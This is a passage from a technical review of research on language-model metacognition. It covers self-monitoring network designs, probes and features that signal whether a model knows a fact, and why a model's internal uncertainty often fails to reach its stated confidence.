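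The most capable models in the study, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but could not recall 25% to 33% of them without first writing out intermediate reasoning. They had more trouble recalling little-known facts and answering questions that reversed the order in which the passage presented the fact. Reversing the order caused no such trouble when the models could choose the answer from a list, so the fact was evidently available in some form.

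If a model has encoded 97 of 100 facts and can directly recall 67 of those, a perfect detector of encoding would flag all 97, including 30 that the model can't recall. Its AUROC for predicting direct recall would be only about 0.55. For models like this, knowing that a fact is in the weights barely helps predict whether the next answer will be right.

The definitions widen this gap somewhat, since a fact counts as encoded after one success but as known only if the model answers all four questions correctly. A long passage may also help a model infer a fact it never stored, although the researchers tried to exclude facts that were easy to guess. Even so, a useful monitor would have to judge whether the model can recall a fact when asked a particular question, which depends on the question's wording and direction as well as on whether the fact is stored.

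A model that could detect whether it had stored a fact could still use that signal to decide whether to think longer or look the fact up. In the study by Calderon and colleagues, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that a model had encoded but could not recall directly. Calderon and colleagues did not build such a signal. They identified encoded facts by giving the model the original passage, which it would not have when a user asks a question.

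## Networks built with a self-monitoring component

Researchers can test the argument for a dedicated component by building one into a network and measuring whether it helps. But a monitor adds weights, a training signal and often computing time, any of which could improve a network without giving it self-knowledge. If a network with 27,000 weights improves when researchers add a monitor with 11,000 more, an ordinary network with 38,000 weights might perform just as well.

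The most informative baseline is an ordinary network of equal size whose weights are all trained together for the task (end-to-end training). A large enough ordinary network could in principle compute whatever the monitor does, so this baseline tests whether the design makes self-monitoring easier to learn. Another useful control keeps the monitor but trains it on meaningless targets.

### Betting on an answer

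In some experiments on awareness, people bet on their own decisions instead of rating their confidence. High bets on right decisions and low bets on wrong ones indicate good metacognition (*Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?*, 2025). Vargas Mazuera's master's thesis, *Metacognitive Architecture for Perceptual and Social Systems* (2025), applies this idea to neural networks in a design called MAPS, which extends a 2010 model by Pasquali, Timmermans and Cleeremans.

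In MAPS, a first network performs the task and also reconstructs its own input. A small second network reads the difference between the input X and the reconstruction X̂:

C = X − X̂

The second network uses C to calculate the activity of two units, one for a high bet and one for a low bet. It therefore measures how well the first network has captured the current input, not what that network has stored. In the games described below, training counts a high bet as right whenever the latest reward exceeds a running average of recent rewards. The bet is not used to choose the action and can affect the first network only through training.

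MAPS also includes a cascade, which makes activity in the first network build up gradually over 50 steps. Vargas Mazuera tested the second network and the cascade separately and together, with 500 runs per setting. Accuracy at detecting stimuli above the detection threshold was 95% for the ordinary network, 96% with the second network, 97% with the cascade and 97% with both. On a test of artificial grammar after brief training, the figures were 54%, 57%, 61% and 62%. The second network did learn to bet, and 85% of its bets on the detection task were right in the full design, but it added little to the accuracy achieved with the cascade alone.

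The second network made more of a difference in some simple video games. The table shows average test scores from three runs per setting. The last column gives scores for actor-critic, a standard method in which one part of the system chooses actions and another judges them.

| Game | Ordinary network | Second network only | Cascade only | Both (MAPS) | Actor-critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 3.1 | 0.6 |
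| Asterix | 2.5 | 5.5 | 1.6 | 4.5 | 2.1 |
| Breakout | 6.1 | 6.2 | 6.8 | 8.1 | 11.7 |
| Space Invaders | 19.7 | 21.0 | 29.6 | 26.8 | 59.3 |
| Freeway | 29.0 | 25.0 | 32.6 | 34.2 | 0.2 |

The thesis's claim that MAPS beat actor-critic in every game is based on T-scores, which divide each method's gain over the ordinary network by the variability of the runs. A large but variable gain can therefore have a lower T-score than a small, steady one. Actor-critic scored more points than MAPS in Breakout and more than twice as many in Space Invaders.

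The second network adds only 1% to 2% to the number of weights, but MAPS took about ten times as long to train on these games as the ordinary network, so the main problem with these comparisons is computing time. The cascade alone took nearly eight times as long as the ordinary network, which makes it the fairer baseline. Adding the second network to the cascade quadrupled the score in Seaquest and nearly tripled it in Asterix, but gave no gain in Space Invaders.

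This is some evidence that the second network helps, but there were only three runs and no control with meaningless bets. The cascade's role is also puzzling because, in the thesis's equations for the games, the first step already sets the hidden state to its full value, and the other 49 steps average that value with itself. Unless the code differs from the equations, the cascade should have no effect in the games.

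MAPS had mixed results in four multi-agent games. In one game about sharing a harvest, it raised the score from 29.2 to 34.5, while the cascade alone did not help. In another harvest game, MAPS raised the score from 19.5 to 25.2, but the cascade alone raised it to 26.1. MAPS did not help in a game about chemical reactions. In a contest over territory, the score fell from 57.9 to 48.5 with MAPS, though three runs are too few to establish a real decline. According to a shorter account of MAPS in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025), it did not beat the best benchmark in the multi-agent tasks.

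Vargas Mazuera also trained networks on several games in sequence, a procedure that often makes a network forget the earlier ones. A system with a second network and extra training terms to discourage forgetting kept an average of 45% of its original score after learning one new game, though results varied widely between runs. After two or more new games, performance fell to the level of random play.

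### Beside the decision or part of it

A monitor may fail to help because nothing in the network depends on its output. Xie (2026) tested this in *Self-Monitoring Benefits from Structural Integration* with a small simulated animal that looks for food and avoids predators in a circular, one-dimensional world. The animal's network has three layers that respond at different speeds, so it can follow both sudden threats and slow changes.

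Xie added three monitoring modules that read the network's current activity. The first takes the hidden states of all three layers and outputs a confidence score, a measure of surprise, and weights for how much attention each layer should receive. The second predicts the network's own hidden states five steps ahead. The third estimates how eventful the present moment is and uses that estimate to adjust how much the agent values future rewards.

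In the side version, most of these outputs return to the network as extra inputs. Training rewards the modules for predicting hidden states accurately, but it doesn't compare the confidence figure with actual successes and failures. The figure barely varied, with a typical standard deviation of 0.0024 on a scale from 0 to 1. When Xie changed it by 0.5, the agent's choice of action stayed practically the same. The signals were of little use to the network because they contained only information already in its hidden states.

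In the wired version, the agent's behaviour depends on the modules. Low confidence makes it explore more, surprise triggers an exchange of information between layers, and the predicted future state feeds directly into the choice of action. Xie compared the versions by the amount of food eaten per death in a changeable world with poisonous food and noisy observations, using 20 runs of 50,000 steps each.

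| Version | Number of weights | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Modules on the side | 37,400 | 0.90 |
| Modules wired into decisions | 38,400 | 1.08 |
| No modules | 26,700 | 1.03 |
| No modules, larger network | 38,649 | 1.18 |
| Modules trained on random targets | Matched to the side version | 0.98 |

Wiring in the modules seemed to help compared with leaving them on the side, but the difference was borderline (p = 0.06). The wired agent did not clearly beat the small network without modules (p = 0.67). The larger ordinary network had the highest average, though its lead over the wired agent could easily be due to chance (p = 0.40). In a more stable world, the wired agent scored higher than the larger ordinary network (1.56 versus 1.33), but scores varied so much that this difference is also inconclusive.

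This is the clearest equal-size comparison in this area, and it provides no good evidence that self-monitoring helped. Xie concludes that monitors should be on the decision path, which is sensible advice for anyone building a monitor, but the experiment does not show that an agent needs one. The test was also very small. The agents barely learned in a two-dimensional world, and Xie did not try the wired version there.

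### Comparing the energy of every answer

MAPS and Xie's agent monitor only current activity. Predictive coding networks offer a confidence measure that also draws on what the network has learned. In these networks each layer predicts the activity of the layer below, and an energy measures how far the predictions miss. Cacioli (2026), in *K-Way Energy Probes for Metacognition Reduce to Softmax*, studied a discriminative version, which learns to classify images, with this energy:

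E = ½ Σ mean‖z(l) − g(l)(z(l+1))‖² + cross-entropy

Here z(l) is the activity at layer l, and g(l) predicts that activity from the layer above. Cross-entropy is the standard penalty for giving the right class a low probability.

To judge an image, the researcher fixes the output to each of K possible classes in turn, lets the hidden layers settle and records the energy. The class with the lowest energy is the answer, and confidence is the gap between the two lowest:

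margin = E(second) − E(first)

No extra training is involved, and the margin goes only to the researcher. It looks richer than the output probabilities because the energy depends on every layer. But Cacioli argues that it carries approximately the same information, as follows:

1. Fixing the output to a class makes the cross-entropy term the same for every class. With ten classes it is always about 1.46, so subtracting one energy from another removes it.
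2. The hidden layers hardly move as they settle. In a trained network the average movement was only about 0.0002 to 0.002 per unit, so their activity stays close to what the image alone produced.
3. The main term that still depends on the class k is the error just below the output, ½ mean‖h − m(k)‖². Here h is the activity of the last hidden layer, and m(k) is the activity that the network predicts for class k, a kind of stored prototype.
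4. If images of class k produce activity that scatters around m(k) in a normal distribution, with the same spread for every class and direction, this term behaves like −log p(h | k) plus a constant.
5. If all classes are equally common, Bayes' rule turns this into −log p(k | h) plus a term that is the same for every class.
6. The network's output probability p(k), which it calculates with the softmax formula given earlier, is its own estimate of p(k | h).

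Putting these together gives:

E(k) ≈ −log p(k) + R(k) + C

margin ≈ log p(first) − log p(second) + R(second) − R(first)

C is the same for every class, and R(k) is what the approximation leaves out. Nothing in training pushes R(k) to track correctness, so the margin should predict correctness about as well as the output probabilities or somewhat worse. Like those probabilities, the margin can be as large for a confident error as for a confident right answer.

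Steps 4 to 6 are the weakest part of the derivation. Cacioli assumes that the prototypes match the hidden activity in the required way, and acknowledges that much of the derivation depends on this assumption. He attributes R(k) mainly to the lower layers, but step 2 implies that their errors should be nearly the same for every class. The mismatch may instead come from treating distances as log-probabilities.

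This measure has the form f(h, M), with the ten prototypes as M. It shows that reading stored knowledge may add nothing, because the output layer has learned nearly the same distinctions from the same images. An image far from every prototype has high energy for all ten classes, which would mark it as unfamiliar, but the margin loses this information because it keeps only the difference between two of the energies.

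Cacioli first tested the prediction in a single training run of a network with 2.1 million weights, using 1,280 photographs in ten classes. The energy margin separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.766, compared with 0.871 for the gap between the two highest output probabilities. Adding noise to the settling process made the energy margin perform worse. When he added a prediction pathway to an ordinary classifier after training, the two measures had much closer AUROCs, 0.767 and 0.777.

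A follow-up paper, *Cross-Entropy Is Load-Bearing* (Cacioli, 2026), repeated the comparison over ten training runs and tested two networks that the derivation doesn't cover. One used squared error instead of cross-entropy, and the other was bidirectional, with predictions running both up and down the layers.

| Network | AUROC of energy margin | AUROC of output probabilities | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
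| Standard, with cross-entropy | 0.760 | 0.842 | −0.082 |
| Squared error instead | 0.799 | 0.836 | −0.037 |
| Bidirectional | 0.832 | 0.824 | +0.008 |

Within the bidirectional network, the energy margin was the better measure in all ten runs, but only slightly, and the standard network's output probabilities were still the best measure in the table. The test also did not produce the large movements in the hidden layers that might have given the energy new information. Cacioli had required ten times the movement of the standard network, but the actual ratio was about 1.6.

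The gap in the standard network is partly due to the choice of baseline. The derivation concerns the difference between the logarithms of the top two probabilities, but the baseline was the plain difference. Probabilities of 60% and 30% have the same log difference as 20% and 10%, but their plain differences are 30 and 10 points. Dividing the logits by a large number makes the plain difference rank images almost as the log difference does. When Cacioli did this, the AUROC of the output levelled off at about 0.784, only about 0.02 above that of the energy margin. The derivation therefore fits better than the original gap suggests.

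Both measures came from the same network, so they had equal numbers of weights. The comparison is a fair test of whether reading a network differently gives better confidence, but not of whether training a network to monitor itself would help. Cacioli also excludes bidirectional networks, networks without cross-entropy, networks whose hidden layers move substantially as they settle, and generative networks that leave the output free. The derivation covers only classification, and it doesn't cover designs with attention or with skip connections, which let information bypass layers. Ordinary language models have both, so the result provides little evidence about them.

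### Deciding when to consult memory

A monitor can also work from outside a finished system. *MetaCOG* (2021) describes one that has access only to the outputs of an object detector, a program that finds objects in images, and not to the detector's stored knowledge. From the outputs for video frames, the monitor infers how likely the detector is to miss each category of object or report one that isn't there.

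In *Look Before You Leap*, Das and Roy (2026) attach to language models a monitor called MARTA that decides when the model should look something up. Many systems search a collection of documents for every question, which takes time and can bring in misleading text. Before deciding whether to search, MARTA calculates the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, the gap between the two highest probabilities, and the variance of the final hidden state. When a model was asked for the capital of France, the entropy was 0.12 and the gap was 0.95, and MARTA skipped the search. When it was asked for details of a technical standard for writing dates, the entropy was 0.84 and the gap was 0.15, and MARTA retrieved a document.

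A small trained network combines the three numbers with the hidden state, compares the result with short descriptions of the available documents, and selects one document or none. MARTA therefore reads the model's current activity and an index of an external memory, but not the facts stored in the model's weights.

MARTA's training objective rewards choosing the document that answers a question over documents that only share words with it. In Das and Roy's formulation, the objective always counts "no document" as a wrong choice, even if the model already knows the answer. It is therefore unclear how training would teach MARTA to recognise what the model knows.

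MARTA rejected 87.6% of misleading documents, compared with 21.8% for a text classifier that ignored the model's internal state. But detecting that a document covers the wrong version of a program requires comparing it with the question, which is possible without access to that internal state. On questions that require combining several facts, MARTA retrieved the necessary text 68.4% of the time, compared with 61.2% for a version without access to the document descriptions and 34.5% for the text classifier. Das and Roy describe MARTA's lead over the restricted version as more than 17 points, but the difference between their reported figures is 7.2 points.

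Das and Roy removed the small network's inputs one at a time and retrained it each time to find out which inputs mattered. Each version has nearly the same number of weights, so this is close to an equal-size comparison. The full system scored 91.5% on retrieval decisions. The score fell to 76.4% without entropy, 81.2% without the hidden state, and 88.5% without the gap between the top two probabilities.

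Removing entropy reduced performance even though that version still received the final hidden state, from which the model calculates its output probabilities and hence their entropy. It lacked the model's large output layer and apparently didn't learn to reproduce the calculation. A summary of the model's uncertainty can therefore make a decision easier to learn even if it adds no new information. The benefit also seems to transfer to other subjects, since MARTA kept a precision above 86% in law, medicine and finance after training only on technical material. But entropy is also low when the model is confident and wrong, so MARTA may skip the search when a search is most needed.

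MARTA is the only one of these designs tested on language models, which had 3 to 8 billion weights. Training left those weights unchanged and adjusted only the monitor, which is less than 0.5% of the model's size. In this respect MARTA is more like the correctness predictors described earlier than a network that develops together with its monitor. Das and Roy did not compare MARTA with a language model of the same total size trained end to end to decide when to search.

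## Signals of knowing that arise in ordinary training

Ordinary training gives a language model some incentive to track what it knows. For example, the model best predicts the text after a familiar basketball player's name by recalling facts about the player, but after an unfamiliar name it does better to use what is typical of players in general. Developers then often train chat models to say when they don't know an answer. A separate computation that detects whether the model knows something might therefore develop without anyone designing it.

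### Features for familiar and unfamiliar names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for such a computation in Gemma 2, a family of open Google models. They used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that rewrite a hidden state as a sum of features, only a few of them active at a time:

x ≈ b + Σ a(j) d(j)

Here x is the hidden state and b is a constant vector. Each feature j has a direction d(j) and an activity a(j), which is usually zero. A feature often corresponds to something a person can name.

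Ferrando and colleagues asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then took the hidden state at the last token of each name and scored every feature:

score = share of unknown names that activate it − share of known names that activate it

A feature that is active on 90% of unknown names and 10% of known ones scores 0.8, the difference between the two rates. To find features for known names, the researchers reversed the subtraction. They ranked each feature by its lowest score across the four types of entity, so a feature that worked only for films would rank low.

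The best features were in the middle layers. One was active on the film *12 Angry Men* and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", and another on the invented titles "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine".

To test whether these features affect behaviour, the researchers changed them in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B and asked it 100 questions about unknown entities. When they strengthened the unknown-entity feature, the model refused almost every question. When they altered the weights so that no layer could write to that feature's direction, it refused much less often. Strengthening the known-entity feature reduced refusals slightly and led the model to invent facts about a nonexistent player called Wilson Brown.

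The autoencoders had learned these features from the model before chat training, so chat training seems to have reused a distinction that the model had already learned from predicting text. However, the effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The added vectors were also about twice as long as the hidden states, so the experiment shows what the features can do more clearly than how much they normally influence the model.

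The features also influence recall. Some attention heads copy facts from the name to the end of the question. They normally attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature made these heads attend less even to names the model knew.

### How a familiar name leads to a false answer

Lindsey cites an earlier case study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, by himself and others at Anthropic, in which the mechanism for recognising an entity appeared to run separately from the mechanisms that retrieve facts about it. Features representing "can't answer" were active by default when a user asked a question, and features for known entities suppressed them. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model did not recognise the name, so the default stayed active and the model declined to answer. Michael Jordan's name suppressed the default, and the model answered "basketball".

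This arrangement can fail when a model recognizes a name but lacks the requested fact. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named a famous paper that he did not write. His name had activated some of the known-entity features, which inhibited the refusal, and the model gave a plausible guess. When the researchers suppressed those features strongly enough, the model refused. The same mechanism could help explain why Cheang and colleagues found that errors based on real associations, such as saying Barack Obama was born in Chicago, were more common for well-known subjects.

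These findings support the argument for a dedicated component in one respect, since the model judges whether it knows something partly through a computation distinct from retrieving the answer. But they also weaken the argument, because that computation arose in training, so a designer did not have to build it in. It also doesn't seem to be the kind of computation the argument calls for. A detector of familiar names can work like an ordinary predictor, g(h), by responding to the hidden state that a name produces, without checking whether the weights hold the requested fact. Lindsey similarly concludes that a model can answer questions about its knowledge through such a circuit without introspecting on its activations.

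### Knowing one fact but not another

Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych (2025), in *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models*, criticise tests based on whole entities because a useful monitor has to distinguish between facts about the same entity. Gemma 2 2B knew some facts but not others about 1,865 of the 3,669 entities in their dataset.

They therefore labelled each fact separately. A fact counted as known if more of the correct answer's tokens ranked among the model's 500 most probable than among the least probable 30% of its vocabulary, and as forgotten if the reverse was true. They trained linear probes on the hidden state at the end of a prompt that named both the entity and the kind of fact, before the model answered. On test prompts, the probes separated known from forgotten facts with an AUROC of about 0.90 for both Gemma 2 2B and 9B.

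In Pythia, a family of open models built to study how training and size affect behaviour, the smallest model scored 0.55, close to chance. The models with 1.4, 6.9 and 12 billion weights all scored about 0.85. A model therefore seems to need a minimum size to develop the signal, but extra size beyond that adds little. The signal also appeared early in training.

This result is less impressive than it looks, because a fact can be labelled as known even if the model would answer wrongly. For example, if "Indian" is the second most probable answer to the question about the Java Trench, the fact is labelled as known even though the model would say "Pacific". The probes may also have learned that some kinds of fact are easier than others, since Tamoyan and colleagues used only four kinds per type of entity and did not compare the probes with a predictor given only the question.

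Ferrando and colleagues also found a feature in the chat model Gemma 2B whose activity just before the answer separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, this feature was most active on passages about unknown or undisclosed information, such as a fire whose cause was still under investigation. It is a fairly weak predictor of errors, but it shows that a concept learned from text about other people's ignorance can also carry information about the model's own ignorance.

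### Where the judgement forms

Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, traced the model's explicit judgement about whether it could answer. They asked Qwen2.5 models for a yes-or-no reply and calculated a score:

J = P(yes) / [P(yes) + P(no)]

If "yes" has a probability of 60% and "no" 20%, J is 0.75. They then used causal tracing, which has three steps:

1. Corrupt the tokens that name the question's subject, which disrupts the judgement.
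2. Restore the original hidden state at one layer.
3. Measure how much of the original judgement returns.

Repeating this for every layer shows where restored information has the greatest effect. In models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights, the effect was strongest about two-thirds of the way through the network. In the 7B model, it peaked at layer 20 or 21 out of 28 for all six versions of the request, including some that replaced "yes" and "no" with numbers or letters. Earlier research with the same method had located factual associations about one-third of the way through. Consistent with this, teaching the 7B model facts mostly changed its early and middle layers, while training its judgement mostly changed the late ones.

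The late peak suggests that the model forms the judgement after it has begun to recall facts, but a simpler explanation is that the model is carrying information from the question to the place where it writes a reply. Restoring hidden states within the question helped mainly in early and middle layers, while restoring those after the question helped mainly in late layers, as one would expect from this transfer whatever the question asks. Fu and colleagues caution that the location depends on the prompt and the intervention, and does not prove that a single, separate mechanism exists.

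Teplica, Liu and colleagues, however, argue in *SCIURus* that factuality and uncertainty share circuits. They studied eight models using causal tracing and a method that switches off parts of the network. The two accounts are compatible if the same early layers supply both the answer and the judgement, and later layers turn that information into a "yes" or "no".

### Whether the judgement follows new knowledge

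The knowledge-change test described earlier checks whether a judge stays accurate when the model's knowledge changes. Fu and colleagues ran a similar test. They taught seven models new facts, trained the models' judgement separately, or did both in sequence. The table shows the accuracy of the answers and the AUROC with which J separated right answers from wrong ones.

| Model | Accuracy before and after learning facts | AUROC before training | After learning facts | After judgement training | After facts, then judgement |
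|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 20%, 22% | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 35%, 41% | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 39%, 51% | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 53%, 60% | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 66%, 72% | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 68%, 72% | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74%, 76% | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.74 |

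Learning facts made all seven models more accurate, but six became worse at judging what they knew. Training that judgement afterwards repaired it and preserved most of the gain in accuracy.

The model's judgement of its answers worsened even when training didn't lower its accuracy on other questions, so general damage to the model may not fully explain the decline. In a larger experiment on Qwen2.5 7B, ordinary training on 5,000 trivia questions raised accuracy on those questions from 68% to 87% but lowered it on other questions from 67% to 55%. Fu and colleagues therefore developed a gentler method, in which the model writes its own response and training corrects only the wrong answer inside it. Accuracy reached 97% on the taught questions and held steady at 68% on the others. The AUROC of the judgement still fell, from 0.70 to 0.58 on the taught questions and from 0.69 to 0.60 on the others.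 The roughly 170 errors left on the taught questions may have been unusually hard to detect, but that doesn't explain the fall on the other questions.

Fu and colleagues then trained an adapter to judge what the model could answer, using labels from several snapshots of the model as it learned. This raised the AUROC on questions outside the lessons to 0.77. In another experiment, they taught the model three batches of facts. They froze one copy of the judge after the first batch and retrained another after every batch. On the same 1,000 questions outside the lessons, the frozen judge's AUROC fell from 0.80 to 0.75, while the retrained judge's stayed at about 0.80.

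The frozen judge's main problem was overconfidence. It answered "yes" to 46% of the questions the model got wrong after the first batch and 75% after the third, while the retrained judge's rate fell to 20%. The frozen judge could still rank questions fairly well, but its threshold for answering "yes" no longer suited the changed model.

Fu and colleagues also used MEMIT, a method that inserts facts by editing the weights directly. The model's accuracy on questions about 200 inserted facts rose from 3.5% to 64%. After the edit, its untrained judgement separated the questions it could answer from those it could not with an AUROC of 0.55, which is near chance, as expected if the judgement does not depend on whether a particular fact is available. The AUROC before the edit was 0.59, but this is a poor baseline because the model had answered only seven of the questions correctly.

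Further tests suggest that the trained judge relies on cues. Fu and colleagues selected 1,149 questions that the model answered wrongly in all 16 attempts. The average J was 0.41 when the wrong answers varied most and 0.81 when the model nearly always gave the same wrong answer. This fits Yax and colleagues' finding that, on unfamiliar material, trained confidence follows how consistent the model's outputs are.

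Fu and colleagues also put short texts before questions. Unrelated words lowered the average J from 0.60 to 0.18, although the model's accuracy rose slightly. A false sentence on the right topic raised J to 0.77, although accuracy slipped from 41% to 40%. Familiar wording can mislead people's feeling of knowing in a similar way. The researchers did not run these tests before the model's judgement training, so the training may have created this reliance on cues.

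Some models may have little internal signal for judgement training to use. Two older models, LLaMA-2 7B and 13B, could learn new answers but had an AUROC of 0.50 after judgement training. They would also have scored 0.50 if the training had left them giving the same judgement on every question, so the result does not show that they lacked an internal signal.

### One uncertainty signal for several tasks

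A model with a general signal of uncertainty should use that same signal whenever it judges its own answers. *Reusable Uncertainty Representations Support Metacognitive Behavior in Llama-3.3-70B* tests this on a much larger model. The researchers first found directions in the model's hidden states that tracked its uncertainty over the answer options in factual multiple-choice questions. They then checked whether the same directions mattered when the model stated its confidence or decided whether to delegate a question.

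The directions carried over to new datasets and to both kinds of judgement. Pushing hidden states along them changed how often the model delegated. Removing the directions had weaker and more selective effects, so the model probably has other ways to reach the same decision.

This is evidence that an ordinary model can reuse one internal signal for several purposes. However, the researchers identified the signal by its relation to the scores the model gives to possible answers, so it may miss confident errors, as output consistency does.

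### Confidence computed before anyone asks

A second-order judgement would need information beyond the probabilities that produced the answer. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, found signs of such a judgement in Gemma 3 27B. They gave the model a trivia question and its own answer, followed by a line break and a request to rate its confidence. The model might work out the rating only when it reaches the request, or it might retrieve an assessment it stored earlier. The hidden state at the line break can distinguish these possibilities because the line break comes before the request, so its hidden state cannot reflect that a rating will be needed.

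Adding a vector for high or low confidence at the line break raised or lowered the rating, most strongly at layers 21 to 25. At the last token before the rating, the same kind of change worked best at layers 30 to 35, which is consistent with information moving from the line break to the rating. Changing the token just after the line break had no effect.

Kumaran and colleagues tested whether the stored information was an assessment of the answer or just the answer itself by swapping hidden states at the line break between questions. Putting the state from a low-confidence answer into a high-confidence case lowered the confidence rating, although the question and answer in the text stayed the same. Swaps between two high-confidence answers caused much less change. The hidden state therefore carried information about confidence that could transfer from one answer to another.

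They then traced the route by blocking attention between particular tokens, using a short prompt that asked for a rating from 0 to 9. The figures below are approximate.

| Blocked connection | Ratings that changed |
|---|---|
| From the rating position to the question and answer | 10% |
| From the rating position to the token after the line break (control) | 10% |
| From the rating position to the line break | 21% |
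| From the line break to the answer | 20% |

The model seems to assess the answer at the line break and retrieve the result when it gives a rating. The changes are modest, which suggests other routes exist. With a longer prompt, blocking the connection from the rating position to the line break had no effect, perhaps because the information passed through the many tokens in between. Kumaran and colleagues describe stored confidence as the main mechanism in their experiments, but not necessarily the only one. Most of the results also held for mathematics and academic questions, for Qwen 2.5 7B, and for Magistral Small, a model that writes out its reasoning.

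The assessment seems separate from the process that produces the answer. Changing the hidden state that produces the first answer token did not affect the rating. Six measures based on the answer's token probabilities together explained only 10% of the variation in ratings, while the hidden state at the line break explained 38%. This is good evidence that a second-order evaluation can arise without a special architecture, which Steyvers and Peters had doubted. The evaluation also does not require a separate description of what the model has stored.

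Despite the extra information, the ratings separated right from wrong answers less well (AUROC 0.71) than the average log-probability of the answer's tokens did (0.75). A second evaluation can therefore be distinct from the first and still predict correctness less well.

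## Why an internal signal may not reach the answer

A model can sound sure of an answer that it would change if asked again. Its hidden states may contain a useful signal of uncertainty, but the signal makes no difference unless it affects the model's choice of words. If much of the signal is lost before it reaches the answer, as Gemma 3 27B's weak confidence ratings suggest, models may mostly need a better connection to signals they already have, rather than a new component to produce them.

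### Weak coupling to the output

In *The Phenomenology of Hallucinations*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) argue that models detect uncertain questions but don't act on the detection. They compared 500 easy factual questions with 2,000 that are unanswerable because they lack necessary context or assume something false. A third set covered mostly misconceptions and obscure subjects, and models answered only 20% to 30% of it correctly.

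At each layer, they averaged the hidden states of the factual questions (μ_F) and of the uncertain ones (μ_U), then calculated the direction from one average to the other:

b = (μ_U − μ_F) / ‖μ_U − μ_F‖

In a late layer of Qwen 2.5, the average position along this direction was −22.5 for factual questions, 93.9 for the hard set and 125.0 for unanswerable questions. The hidden states for uncertain questions also varied in more directions around each point. Ruscio and Thompson report that this local dimensionality is two to three times higher, but in their figures for Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen models, the ratio is only 1.3 to 1.6.

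A signal is weakly coupled to the output if changing it barely changes the probabilities of the next token. This can happen because the model's last step, which turns the final hidden state into logits, amplifies some directions much more than others. Suppose x measures the evidence for "Pacific", u measures uncertainty, and the model chooses between "Pacific" and "unsure" according to:

logit(Pacific) − logit(unsure) = 2x − 0.01u

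When x is 1 and u is 0, "Pacific" has a probability of 88%. Raising u to 20 lowers this only to 86%, although a probe could read u perfectly. If the weight on u were 0.2 instead of 0.01, the same change would lower the probability to 12%.

To measure coupling in real models, Ruscio and Thompson moved hidden states a tiny distance ε along b and calculated how much the output distribution p changed:

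F(b) ≈ D[p(h), p(h + εb)] / ε²

In Llama 3.2 3B, sensitivity to small changes along the uncertainty direction b, measured by F, fell from 12.8 in the early layers to 5.9 in the late ones. It fell almost equally along a random direction, from 12.7 to 6.0, so the late layers were less sensitive to small changes in general, not specifically to changes in uncertainty. Large pushes along b changed the most probable token 66% of the time in the late layers, compared with 43% for random directions, so the uncertainty signal can affect the output.

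Another measurement supports their account better. Ruscio and Thompson calculated which change to the hidden state would most increase the scores of words such as "unsure" and "maybe". The direction of this change was almost perpendicular to b at every depth, so moving the hidden state along b can change the model's output without adding expressions of doubt.

The researchers then used a classifier to connect a middle-layer hidden state directly to the output. The classifier estimated how likely a question was to be uncertain, and they raised the score of a word such as "unsure" in proportion to that estimate. On the hard set, refusals rose from 0% to 100% in Llama 3.2 3B and to 99.75% in Qwen 2.5 3B. The information was clearly available, and this simple connection was enough to use it. However, models can answer some of the hard set, so refusing all of it discards right answers along with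 wrong ones. The classifier had learned to recognise a kind of question, perhaps from its wording or obscurity, rather than which answers the model knew.

### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) used a more precise measure of what a model could answer. They sampled 50 answers to each question from models with 7 to 8 billion weights and trained a linear probe to predict the share that was right. They trained another probe to predict the confidence the model stated when asked only for a rating. For Qwen2.5-7B, the probes explained up to 55% of the variation in accuracy and 85% in stated confidence on new questions.

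Each probe reads one direction in the space of hidden states. The cosine similarity between the two directions was below 0.04 in every layer, so they were nearly perpendicular. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has a good estimate of its accuracy but doesn't use it when stating its confidence.

Two signals can be correlated even if their directions are perpendicular. A chart plots height and weight on perpendicular axes, yet taller people tend to be heavier. The measured similarity also depends on the method, and it reached 0.26 for the rating-only prompt when Miao and Ungar estimated each direction by subtracting average hidden states. But they also compared sets of ten directions for each property and found them about as far apart as random sets, which supports their conclusion.

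The similarity fell to −0.63 when the prompt required both a rating and a solution. Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination" and suggest that solving a problem interferes with judging it. But their prompt requires the rating first, and the hidden states come from the end of the prompt, before the model has written any reasoning. The reversal may instead reflect how the model prepares for a combined task.

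To improve the ratings, they adjusted the model's hidden states until its stated confidence matched the accuracy probe's estimate. On mathematics problems, this reduced expected calibration error from 14.9% to 3.7% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 35.1% to 3.3% for Mistral-7B and from 36.0% to 10.7% for Qwen2.5-7B. The model can therefore state much better calibrated confidence. But the estimate comes from a probe trained on correctness labels, so it may fail on new topics as other trained predictors do.

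Adjusting a model's stated confidence can remove much of its calibration error without using hidden states. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), researchers adjusted four models' stated confidence to match the success rate observed at each confidence level. Calibration error fell from 0.16–0.27 to 0.005–0.032. Such adjustments never reverse the order of two ratings, so they can't improve discrimination. The ratings helped predict when each model would decline to answer, which suggests that some of the internal signal reaches both words and behaviour.

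### Confidence before and after solving

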